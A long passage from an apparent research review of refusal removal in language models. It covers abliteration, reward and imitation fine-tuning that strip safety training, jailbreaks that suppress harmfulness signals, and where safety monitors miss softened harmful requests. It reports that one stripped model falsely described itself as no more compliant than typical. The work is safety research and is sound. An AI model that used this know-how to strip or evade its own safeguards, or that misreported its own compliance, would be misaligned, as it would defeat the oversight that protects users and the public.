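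Adding a direction and ablating it can give different results without contradiction. For example, requests about weapons might produce the signal (4, 1) on two axes, requests for a medical diagnosis (1, 3), and harmless requests (0, 0). Later layers might then add the two numbers and refuse if the total is above 2.

- Adding 3 units along either axis makes the model refuse everything, including a request for a cake recipe.
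- Deleting axis 1 leaves a total of 1 for weapons, which the model now answers, and 3 for the diagnosis, which it still refuses.
- Deleting the direction of the average refused request, (2.5, 2), moves weapons to (1.07, −1.34) and the diagnosis to (−1.07, 1.34). Both totals are close to zero, and the model answers both.

The mixed direction works because the later layers respond to the sum of the two numbers, and (2.5, 2) points almost exactly in the direction that increases that sum fastest. In a model like this, "one direction" describes what triggers refusal well, but not what the model represents. After the mixed edit, requests about weapons and requests for a diagnosis lie on opposite sides of the harmless ones. A probe for either topic would succeed, but no single straight line could separate both topics from the harmless requests.

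Joad and colleagues found some evidence for this arrangement in real models. Using a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a few active features, they found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. Their 11 directions looked like different mixtures of these features. The dominant and smaller directions in the jailbreak experiments fit the same pattern. It seems likely that abliteration mostly removes a shared final signal and leaves much of what feeds into it. Separate tests are needed to show whether what remains includes harm recognition and moral judgment.

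### Models that reason before they answer

A conventional chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first words of its answer, so a direction measured at the end of the prompt can capture most of the decision. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which may be many sentences long, and could decide at any point in it.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five final answers for each chain. If whether a model would refuse were settled before it began reasoning, answers that followed different chains would vary no more than answers that followed the same chain. In all four models, refusal varied much less once the chain was fixed, and in GPT-OSS-20B the chain almost fully determined whether the model refused.

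Models differ in how early the chain of thought determines whether they comply. The researchers chose 32 prompts per model for which the chain clearly drove the outcome, and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of it. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety policies, the outcome was determined gradually over the chain. The models differ in both size and training, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

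Ablating a refusal direction made all four reasoning models more compliant, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent. The effect on compliance is plausibly less reliable because once a model has written in its chain of thought that a request breaks the rules, those words become part of its input, and it can process them through directions that the edit did not remove. For the same reason, a measurement at the last token of the prompt may miss much of what survives in a reasoning model.

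### Damage to other abilities

In the original experiments, ablation had little effect on most standard tests but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the test on seven models. The average score was 58.2 without intervention, 52.6 after ablating the difference of means, and 55.1 after ablating a direction they had optimised to leave harmless answers unchanged. The optimised direction avoided over 40 per cent of the loss, which suggests that the difference of means contains things besides refusal. It includes anything that tends to differ between the two sets of prompts, and perhaps also some general readiness to contradict the user.

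Young compared several abliteration tools. The study covers 16 models, but for half of them it records only whether the tools ran. It gives test scores before and after the edit for three models. The results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Edit chosen by automated search | First single-pass edit | Second single-pass edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
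| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of these differences could be noise. The 18.8-point loss in Yi-1.5-9B is too large to be noise, and the 4.5-point loss in DeepSeek-7B probably isn't noise either. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, no score changed by more than 1.6 points.

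Young suggests that circuits for mathematics may overlap with circuits for refusal. The other two edits of Yi-1.5-9B left arithmetic intact, which counts against a strong version of this idea. But those edits might have removed less refusal, and the study reports refusal rates only for the search-based edits. Separating the two explanations would require comparing edits that remove the same amount of refusal. Kabir and Tiganj's abliterated Llama complied with nearly every request and lost nothing in arithmetic, which suggests that the damage is avoidable in some models.

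Young also used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the search-based edits changed the models' predictions for the first word of a reply to harmless prompts. The divergence is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Across eight models it ranged from 0.04 to 1.65, and it was highest in the two models that still refused most often. The tool changed those two models a lot but failed to isolate refusal, so the larger changes weren't the result of removing refusal more thoroughly.

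The study overcounted the remaining refusals because it treated any reply containing a word like "illegal" or "sorry" as a refusal. By this method, the edited models answered 72 per cent of one set of harmful prompts, but the figure was 96 per cent when a trained classifier classified the replies. Most of the difference came from replies that gave a warning and then answered anyway, so abliteration had removed the refusal in these replies but left the disclaimer.

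### Reports of injected concepts

Abliteration can also change how a model responds to questions unrelated to harmful requests, such as whether it detects a change to its own activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a vector for a concept such as bread to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At a modest injection strength, the original model answered yes in 10.8 per cent of trials with an injection and in none without one. An abliterated version answered yes in 63.8 per cent of trials with an injection and 7.3 per cent without. It also named the correct concept in 24.1 per cent of trials, compared with 4.6 per cent for the original.

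The rise in false alarms is small but not trivial. If half of all trials include an injection, about one in ten of the abliterated model's positive reports is wrong, compared with none of the original's. But a general tendency to say yes would have raised the detection and false-alarm rates together, and the gap between them instead widened from about 11 percentage points to 56.

As a control, the researchers also ablated a random direction, matched in magnitude to the refusal edit. In most settings, this left the gap at or below its value in the unedited model. They ran the comparison on five models from different developers, and ablating the refusal direction widened the gap in all of them. With the most favourable combination of layer and strength for each model, the improvement ranged from 15 to 58 points. Averaged over layers at the modest strength, the gain was negligible in one of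 the five.

The likely explanation is that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that the refusal direction carries some of that denial. In a separate experiment that supports this, the researchers trained the same five models on pairs of answers in which the preferred one affirmed some functional counterpart of inner states. Reports of real injections then rose in every model at the modest strength. Training on emotional language instead produced mostly false alarms.

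In Gemma, abliteration changed a behaviour while leaving most of the mechanism behind it intact. In the original model, certain "gate" features in the later layers are most active when nobody has injected anything, and they push the model towards answering no. An injection suppresses them, which lets the model answer yes. The base model shows this pattern only weakly, so post-training seems to have built most of it, as it did refusal. The pattern survives abliteration, but some of the earlier features that suppress the gates track the model's reports less closely than before. The researchers suggest that the edited model may be using evidence that the original did not.

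## Does a model that no longer refuses still recognise harm?

A model could still recognise harm after abliteration removes its final refusal signal, provided that it represents harmfulness separately from refusal and the edit leaves that representation intact. Most of the evidence suggests that this is what happens. But much of it comes from models that still have their safety training, and some of the tests were almost certain to give this result whether or not it was true.

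### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few special tokens after the user's last word to mark where the model's answer begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these closing tokens are missing. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at the closing tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. So they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt.

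At each position, Zhao and colleagues located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. They also checked neighbouring positions and found that only the instruction's last token grouped requests by harmfulness.

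Subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at that token gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to the activations on harmless requests makes a model refuse them, so we can't tell from refusals alone that the two directions do different things.

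To tell recognition of harm from refusal, the team followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", so recognising harm and refusing called for opposite answers. Asked about making a cake, an unaltered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Asked about making a bomb, an unaltered model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

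The harmfulness result is more informative than the refusal result, because merely pushing the model towards refusing would be very unlikely to produce "Certainly". The refusal result is ambiguous. The bomb example suggests that the refusal direction makes "No" likelier whatever the request, and in reply to a reader Zhao and colleagues agree that it works in a fairly shallow way, by eliciting the words that models use to refuse. If so, the "No" about the cake might mean that the model still judged the request harmless, or the model might have changed its judgment and said "No" anyway.

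Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harmfulness direction, which reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama result disappeared in a second version of the test, which matched the size of the push to that of a random control direction.

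The choice of token can also distort the measurement. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token and found that, in 71 of 75 runs, the identity of that token explained where prompts fell along the direction. If harmful prompts in a collection more often end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, a direction fitted at that token will partly measure punctuation. It still seems to measure something more, because among prompts ending in the same token, positions along the direction correlated at 0.74 between models trained by the same recipe.

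The experiment most relevant to stripped models is by Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They report that this had minimal impact on harmfulness as measured by the clusters. They also propose a safeguard, Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activation resembles the harmful cluster more than the harmless one. They report that on persuasively worded harmful prompts that had got past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests.

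This is fairly direct evidence that a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing. But the evidence is coarse, because the two clusters could move much closer together without changing which one a request is nearer to. A signal that had lost half its strength might still pass this test.

### How moral content and refusal develop in training

If a model learns to recognise harm in pre-training, there is less reason to expect undoing its safety training to remove that ability. Reblitz-Richardson studied when moral content and refusal appear in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training.

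Reblitz-Richardson measured moral content using three collections of text (short stories about people's actions, fables, and statements about everyday conduct). For each collection, he computed a difference of means between moral and neutral examples, averaging over all the tokens of the text. The three directions span a three-dimensional moral subspace. After 1,000 steps of pre-training, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its state at the end of pre-training, and this later rose to 0.999. Post-training then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757. All of the rotation happened in the first stage, in which the model imitates example conversations, and none during preference training or reinforcement learning.

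The refusal direction has only a weak precursor in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson computed the difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and compared it with the refusal direction of the finished model. The cosine was 0.155, which is low but above chance, since 95 per cent of random directions with the same covariance as the activations scored below 0.070. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the 800 prompts agreed almost perfectly. The precursor settled into its final form over 13 checkpoints late in pre-training, but it wasn't turning into the refusal direction, since the cosine between the two stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

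The paper exaggerates the contrast by setting 0.155 beside 0.999. The 0.999 is the moral subspace's score between two states within pre-training, whereas the 0.155 is refusal's score between the model before and after post-training. The moral subspace scores 0.757 over that same interval, still about five times as high as refusal. Reblitz-Richardson also measured moral content across ordinary text, but refusal at a template token just before the answer. A model learns what that token is for mainly in post-training, so some of the low refusal score may come from the base model's unfamiliarity with it.

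Even with those caveats, post-training seems to create most of the refusal direction, while most of the moral content seems to come from pretraining. That would make it possible to remove the refusal direction without removing the moral content.

### What remains after the edit

Reblitz-Richardson tested this by deleting the refusal direction from three chat models, editing the matrices that write to the residual stream at one layer of each. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests and accuracy on 48 moral scenarios with a forced choice of answer, in per cent:

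| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 | 0.0 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0 | 47.5 | 75 | 60.4 |

In all three models, freshly trained linear probes for moral content were 100 per cent accurate before and after the edit. The effective dimension of the moral content, roughly the number of directions it is spread over, stayed at 5.

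The probe result is weaker than it looks, because a test that a barely trained model can pass is too easy to detect a moderate loss. The same kind of probe scored 100 per cent at all 25 of the OLMo checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson examined, from early pre-training onwards. A harder test was available that leaves room for scores to fall. Reblitz-Richardson also classified texts with a single moral direction, to check that the direction didn't depend on memorised wording, and accuracy ranged from about 67 to 97 per cent.

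The probes also measure moral content in stories, not harmfulness in requests. Reblitz-Richardson found that the two only partly overlap. In GPT-OSS-20B, only 18 per cent of the harmfulness direction lies inside the moral subspace, though the overlap is larger in OLMo. An edit could therefore damage a model's ability to recognise harm while the moral probes stay at 100 per cent.

The forced-choice scores are more informative, though they cover only 48 scenarios. OLMo gained two scenarios and Qwen lost three, so neither change means much, but Llama lost seven. Ablating random directions by the same amount left Llama's accuracy at 74.7 per cent on average, with a spread of less than a point. A half-strength edit lowered its score by four scenarios while it was still refusing 90 per cent of harmful requests. In Llama, the refusal direction seems to carry something that the model also uses for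 moral judgment.

Llama also kept refusing 47.5 per cent of the time. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a difference between model families, but the edit covered only one layer, and Kabir and Tiganj's abliterated version of the same Llama model complied with nearly every request. The remaining refusals are probably due more to the edit than to Llama itself. GPT-OSS-20B is a more convincing exception, because the best single direction could reverse only 4 per cent of its refusals while keeping the output coherent.

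Another experiment shows how much the details of an edit can matter. Instead of changing OLMo's weights, Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction out of one layer's output while the model ran. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests, with the model newly refusing 33 and newly answering 17. Doing the same with five random directions changed none of the model's decisions. So the refusal direction clearly affects the decision at that layer, but removing it there does not eliminate refusal.

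### What the decision to refuse depends on

To find out which information leads to refusal, Reblitz-Richardson used patching on pairs of closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about keeping honest records of them. Copying activations from one request into the model's processing of the other moves the model along its refusal direction, and also along a second direction that tracks whether it will approve or disapprove of something. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part that lay within the leading 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions of moral content, and measured how much of the full effect this reproduced in OLMo:

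| Directions copied | Share of effect on refusal | Share of effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Copying more moral directions kept changing the judgment, but refusal stopped changing after the third. Copying the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal, about as much as the moral directions ever did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harmfulness and makes little use of the wider moral content available to the model.

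There are two reasons for caution. With 42 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between judgment and refusal, on a closely related measure, runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to determine whether the gap exists. Also, if the harmfulness direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, the other two-thirds comes from another difference between the paired requests, which the experiment doesn't identify.

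In Llama, by contrast, refusal appears to draw on moral content broadly. Copying the moral content at layer 12 reproduced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgment, while copying harmfulness alone reproduced 59 per cent of the effect on refusal. In OLMo, copying the moral content at the same layer reproduced 43 per cent of the effect on refusal and 53 per cent of the effect on judgment. The gap between refusal and judgment is small at that layer in both models. The clearer difference is that moral content accounts for about twice as much of refusal in Llama as in OLMo. Qwen's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. For GPT-OSS there are only cosine similarities, and by that measure its refusal direction is closer to harmfulness than to the rest of its moral content.

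This would explain why Llama's moral judgment got worse after the edit. If refusal draws on broad moral content, a refusal direction computed from examples will contain some of that content, and deleting the direction will delete it too. But only one model shows the pattern, and the models also differ in training data, size and tokenizer.

### Harmful requests that models answer anyway

Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests still register as harmful when a model accepts them. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a much weaker signal for such requests in Gemma-4-31B-IT, an unmodified model. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wordings with the same intent. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct and 12 of the blunt. For 86 per cent of the requests that it refused when blunt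 but answered when softened, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful, which suggests that the model wasn't simply giving innocent answers to milder questions.

Karne measured harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues did, and expressed it in standard deviations of a pool of harmless prompts. Requests the model refused averaged between +3.1 and +4.9, depending on the wording, while those it answered averaged between +1.2 and +1.5. If the harmless average is taken as zero, the indirectly worded requests that the model answered were slightly closer to the harmless prompts than to the refused requests, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues saw in older models. A version of Latent Guard, set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, caught 66 per cent of the refused indirect requests and 24 per cent of the answered ones.

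Karne followed 284 requests that the model refused in the direct wording and answered in the indirect one. The same request's measured harmfulness fell by 2.4 standard deviations when its wording softened, so the answered requests aren't just a milder selection. Part of what researchers call harmfulness may be bluntness. In Qwen3Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect wordings to the activations on indirect requests. The share of these requests that the model flagged rose from 26 to 100 per cent, and a difference computed from harmless requests alone raised it nearly as much.

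Jailbreaks can have a similar effect. According to *HARC* (2026), they work by suppressing the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins its answer, so the model can fail to recognise harm as well as fail to refuse.

Stripping a model's safety training doesn't necessarily weaken its harm recognition. A normal model presumably answers an indirect request partly because the harm signal is weak. Abliteration makes the model answer blunt requests as well, but the signal for those may remain as strong as before. Karne's results show that recognition was already patchy before stripping, so a derivative that kept all of it would still miss many harmful requests phrased politely.

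A strong harm signal does not always lead to refusal. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some layers to save computation. On one set of jailbreak prompts, skipping layers raised the rate of harmful responses from 8.33 per cent to as much as 41.67 per cent. Yet a linear probe at layer 16 scored a harmful prompt as more harmful than a harmless one 94.6 per cent of the time. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a reading on the dangerous side at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

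Skipping a single later layer sometimes turned a refusal into compliance. The layer-16 probe confidently identified one request to write fake news as harmful, and the model refused it when layer 21 ran but complied when that layer was skipped. Such cases were rare. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance for 6 combinations of prompt and layer, and left 170 other refusals unchanged. Most refusals therefore don't depend on any one late layer, but some of the later computation has to turn recognition into refusal, and damage there can leave recognition intact. Nobody had trained these models to comply with harmful requests, so recognition can become separated from refusal without anyone trying to separate them.

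### The conflict over base models

If pre-training alone teaches a model to recognise harm, base models should show it. The measurements disagree. OLMo's moral content was perfectly decodable before post-training, while two Llama base models that Messenger tested showed almost no separation between harmful and harmless requests. The two results come from quite different measurements:

| | OLMo-3 base | Llama base models |
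|---|---|---|
| Text | Moral and neutral stories and statements | 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched in wording |
| Position | Average over the tokens of the text | Final token |
| Measure | Accuracy of a trained linear probe | Separation along the line between the two means |
| Result | 100% | 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations |

Some of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. Llama-3.1-8B has a separation of 0.69. If both groups follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between their means would be right about 63 per cent of the time. A trained probe might do far better on the same activations, but nobody has reported that test for the Llama base models.

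*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace, tested 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B on harmful and harmless requests. Its harmfulness directions ranked the two groups correctly at least 90 per cent of the time even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, because the groups used different words. After a language model rewrote the test prompts in new vocabulary, the early figure fell to between 60 and 80 per cent, then rose over the course of training. The drop makes OLMo's 100 per cent on moral texts less impressive, but the later rise suggests that the model does learn to recognise harm during pre-training. Directions from late pre-training also worked on the post-trained checkpoints, and adding them to the finished chat model's activations modestly changed how often it refused.

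Messenger's prompts give a probe much less to exploit. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. Both questions end in the same words, so the model's representation of the final token can differ only if the model has carried information forward from earlier in the question. That information is useful to a chat model, which is about to answer or refuse. A base model only has to predict the text after the question mark, and the harmfulness of the question may matter little for that. It could represent the harm clearly at the word "explosive" and hardly at all at the end. Averaging over every token, as Reblitz-Richardson did, would pick up such a signal.

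The chat format may also matter, because a base model's response to a harmful request depends heavily on format. Messenger mentions a chat template only for the behavioural test, and base models usually come without one. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave the OLMo base model 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts and supplied the first few tokens of its reply. An apologetic opening made it refuse safe and unsafe requests alike. Two other openings used the word "Okay" and differed only in what came before it. The first led to harmful responses on 42.4 per cent of the unsafe prompts, and the second on 0.2 per cent. With the second, the model refused selectively, much as the chat version does. Given a suitable cue, this base model can therefore distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones and act on the difference, which a measurement without the cue might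 miss.

Noise from a single high-variance dimension could also shrink the separation measured in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson found that one of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct holds 32 per cent of the variance at ordinary text tokens, though not at the template token before the answer. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because one dimension holds 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, yet Messenger measured a separation of 2.75 in the Qwen base model.

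None of this explains why the model families differ. With the same kind of measurement, Messenger found a separation of 5.29 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, about the same as in safety-trained chat models. The low Llama figures therefore can't be due to a lack of safety training, or to the prompts, token position or measure, since all of these were the same for the Gemma base model. Using only 16 pairs leaves a lot of uncertainty, but the upper end of the interval for Llama-3.1-8B is still only 2.70. Perhaps the Gemma and Qwen base models saw more conversations and instructions in pre-training, which would teach them to sum up a request by the time they reach its last token. To test that, researchers would have to run the same pairs through base models from all the families, with and without a chat format, and train a fresh probe at every token position.

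## Do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct editing leave the same interior?

Most of the evidence that harm recognition survives the loss of refusal comes from abliterated models or from models with their safety training intact. Abliteration deletes a single direction, so much else might well survive. Further training does not target a single direction, and two derivatives that comply equally often may have undergone quite different internal changes.

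Kabir and Tiganj made the most direct comparison, between abliterated, imitation-trained and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Imitation training and reward training both used 64 harmful prompts from the same collection. On two other collections of harmful requests, the original Qwen averaged 1.04 and 1.60 on a scale where 5 is most harmful, while all six modified models averaged about 4.6 to 5.0.

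The derivatives look less alike on a broader test, which also checks whether a harmful answer is valid rather than made up. Llama complied with 81 per cent of the test's requests after reward training, 78 per cent after abliteration and 46 per cent after imitation training. The imitation-trained version gave compliant and valid answers to 31 per cent of the requests.

### The cost to other abilities

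Imitation did the most damage by a wide margin. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Model | Original | Abliteration | Reward | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | Qwen | 55.4 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| | Llama | 73.9 | 74.2 | 69.7 | 42.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Qwen | 68.9 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 24.9 |
| | Llama | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | Qwen | 85.4 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 71.3 |
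| | Llama | 68.3 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Qwen | 62.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 45.9 |
| | Llama | 55.0 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| Recognising hateful text (ToxiGen) | Qwen | 83.4 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 58.7 |
| | Llama | 84.9 | 83.0 | 76.0 | 43.2 |
| Resisting stereotypes (BBQ) | Qwen | 77.2 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 44.7 |
| | Llama | 64.1 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 38.0 |

Llama's fall from 73.9 to 42.4 on ARC-Easy is hard to dismiss. Multiple-choice tests of this kind compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so a derivative can't lose marks for a badly worded reply. The coding score of zero is more ambiguous, since a model that puts its code in the wrong format also fails every problem.

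Imitation training damaged Qwen less, and its ARC-Easy score rose. But an earlier version of the study reported that imitation-trained Qwen scored 34.8 per cent in coding and 9.1 per cent in school arithmetic, compared with 71.3 and 74.6 per cent in the current version. Other scores, including instruction following, are identical in the two versions, which suggests that the evaluation changed rather than the model. Imitation is the most damaging method in both versions, but how much it damaged Qwen is uncertain.

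Kabir and Tiganj describe the reward-trained models as remarkably similar to the originals. That description fits Qwen well but Llama less so. Reward-trained Llama lost 10 points on TruthfulQA and 15 on BBQ, while abliterated Llama lost about 4 on TruthfulQA and 2 on BBQ.

Reward training also made the models more likely to answer questions about things that don't exist as if they were real, an effect most of these benchmarks miss. Llama did this 16 per cent of the time originally, 97 per cent after reward training and 12.5 per cent after abliteration. Qwen's rate rose from 61 per cent to 99 after reward training and to 76 after abliteration. The judge rewarded compliance without signalling where it should stop, so the training seems to have taught a general readiness to go along with whatever the user asks.

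### Stated judgments and a prompt to reflect

The researchers also had each derivative judge harmful requests instead of answering them. They asked how far a request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it called for. The model answered with a letter that stood for a point on a scale, and the researchers measured its judgment by the probabilities it assigned to the letters.

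In both families, reward-trained models judged requests about the same way as the original models, but complied with requests they rated as violations. The judgments collapsed after imitation training. After abliteration, they stayed close to the original model's in Llama but got noticeably worse in Qwen.

The abliteration result is the opposite of Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the edit hurt moral judgment more in Llama than in Qwen. The two tests measure different things, and the edits differed too. Still, the table above gives some support for Qwen's loss, since abliteration lowered Qwen's score at recognising hateful text by 15 points and Llama's by 2. The other abilities an edit removes along with refusal may depend on the particular edit as much as on the model family.

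The collapse after imitation may come from weaker instruction following rather than a loss of harm recognition. Choosing the letter that stands for 9 requires following an instruction, and imitation cut both models' instruction-following scores by more than half. Asking the models to rate something neutral in the same format, such as the length of the request, would show how much of the collapse comes from weaker instruction following.

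Models' descriptions of themselves are even less reliable. The researchers asked models whether they were more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. The original Llama answered yes, while reward-trained Qwen answered no, even though it complied with nearly everything.

In another experiment, Kabir and Tiganj put a short instruction before harmful requests, telling the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. In reward-trained Qwen, the harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00, about the same as the unaltered model's. In imitation-trained Qwen, it fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. This looks like evidence that safety knowledge stays usable after reward training but not after imitation training.

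Llama is an exception to this pattern. A few sentences in the prompt brought imitation-trained Llama down from 4.9 to 2.5, even though it scored lower than imitation-trained Qwen on every test in the table. Such a large effect would be unlikely if imitation had destroyed whatever a model needs in order to refuse.

The instruction comes close to telling the model to refuse, so a derivative that follows instructions well might refuse any request. That could explain some of the gap between the reward-trained and imitation-trained models, but it can't explain the gap between the two imitation-trained models, whose instruction-following scores are almost the same.

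### Activations and the old refusal direction

Kabir and Tiganj compared the models' internals using CKA, which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and representational similarity analysis, which compares how far apart each model places those inputs. By both measures and in both families, the reward-trained models stayed closest to the originals on harmful prompts.

The CKA values mean little on their own, because with 128 harmful prompts and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, pure noise would score about 0.97 by Murphy and colleagues' approximation. This inflation comes from comparing each prompt with itself. The distance-based method normally leaves those comparisons out and ranks the routes in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values.

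The researchers then measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the original model's refusal direction. Abliteration removed almost all of this gap, as expected. Reward-trained models kept much more of it than imitation-trained ones.

A model stripped of its safety training by reinforcement learning still produces much of the signal that made the original refuse, but it complies anyway. Either its later layers respond to the signal differently, or training has added something elsewhere that outweighs it.

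The repair experiment patched the derivatives along the original's refusal direction, with an adjustable strength λ. With λ = 1, the derivative gets exactly the original's value on the same prompt, and a larger λ overshoots it. Kabir and Tiganj tried a range of layers and strengths, with random directions as a control. The abliterated models responded best, the reward-trained ones less well, and the imitation-trained ones hardly at all.

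That ranking is not necessarily a ranking of damage, because the size of the push depends on how much of the signal is missing. Suppose that harmful requests put the original at 10 along the refusal direction and that it refuses above 6. With λ = 1, the repair moves an abliterated derivative from 0 to 10. A reward-trained derivative might sit at 8, where it would already refuse if its later layers worked as before, so something other than the strength of the signal must have changed. The repair adds only 2, so a weak result is expected and need not mean deep damage. If an imitation-trained derivative at 4 gets a push of 6 and still complies, that result is more informative, because it suggests that the later layers no longer turn this direction into a refusal.

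The strong repair of abliterated models was also unsurprising. Abliteration doesn't change the matrices that read from the residual stream, so the later layers should still respond once the signal is restored.

Kabir and Tiganj used reward training to produce separate derivatives, each trained on eight prompts from a single category such as privacy or deception. The derivatives became harmful across a wide range of 16 categories, and their activations closely resembled one another's. We would expect this if reward training changes a final decision that many kinds of refusal share, rather than the model's knowledge of any one kind of harm.

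### The route or the settings?

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that abliteration suppresses one localised feature, reward training keeps the internal geometry but redirects behaviour, and imitation causes broad drift that is hard to repair.

However, the two kinds of training also differed in learning rate, which was a hundred times as high for imitation. Both used the same optimiser, which typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. One step of imitation could therefore move the model about as far as a hundred steps of reward training. From this alone, one would expect the imitation-trained models to end up further from the originals.

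Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge the mismatch and explain how it arose. When they stopped imitation training early, the derivatives complied noticeably less than the reward-trained ones, and when they trained longer to close the gap, the models degraded further. The trade-off is real at the settings they used, but gentler ones might have given a better result.

The differences between Qwen and Llama also suggest that the same method does not always do the same damage. With the same settings, imitation lowered Qwen's coding score by 14 points and reduced Llama's to zero.

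Imitation can be far less destructive than this. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples, using adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and learn a small correction to them. The resulting models complied with 95 per cent of harmful coding requests on average. Llama-3.1-8B's score on HumanEval fell from 37.2 to 31.1 per cent, whereas in Kabir and Tiganj's study it fell from 68.3 per cent to zero. The two teams must have run or scored the model differently to get such different starting scores, but that could hardly explain why it lost a sixth of its score in one study and all of it in the other. Across the five models Tian and Li's team tested, the average score fell from 42.0 to 38.2 per cent, and one model improved.

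These derivatives differed from the originals in more than their compliance with harmful requests. Tian and colleagues report that the derivatives refused 59 per cent of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 4 per cent for the originals. That would be very strange for models that comply with nearly all harmful requests. The automated judge may have misread the replies, or the training may have made the models' refusals erratic.

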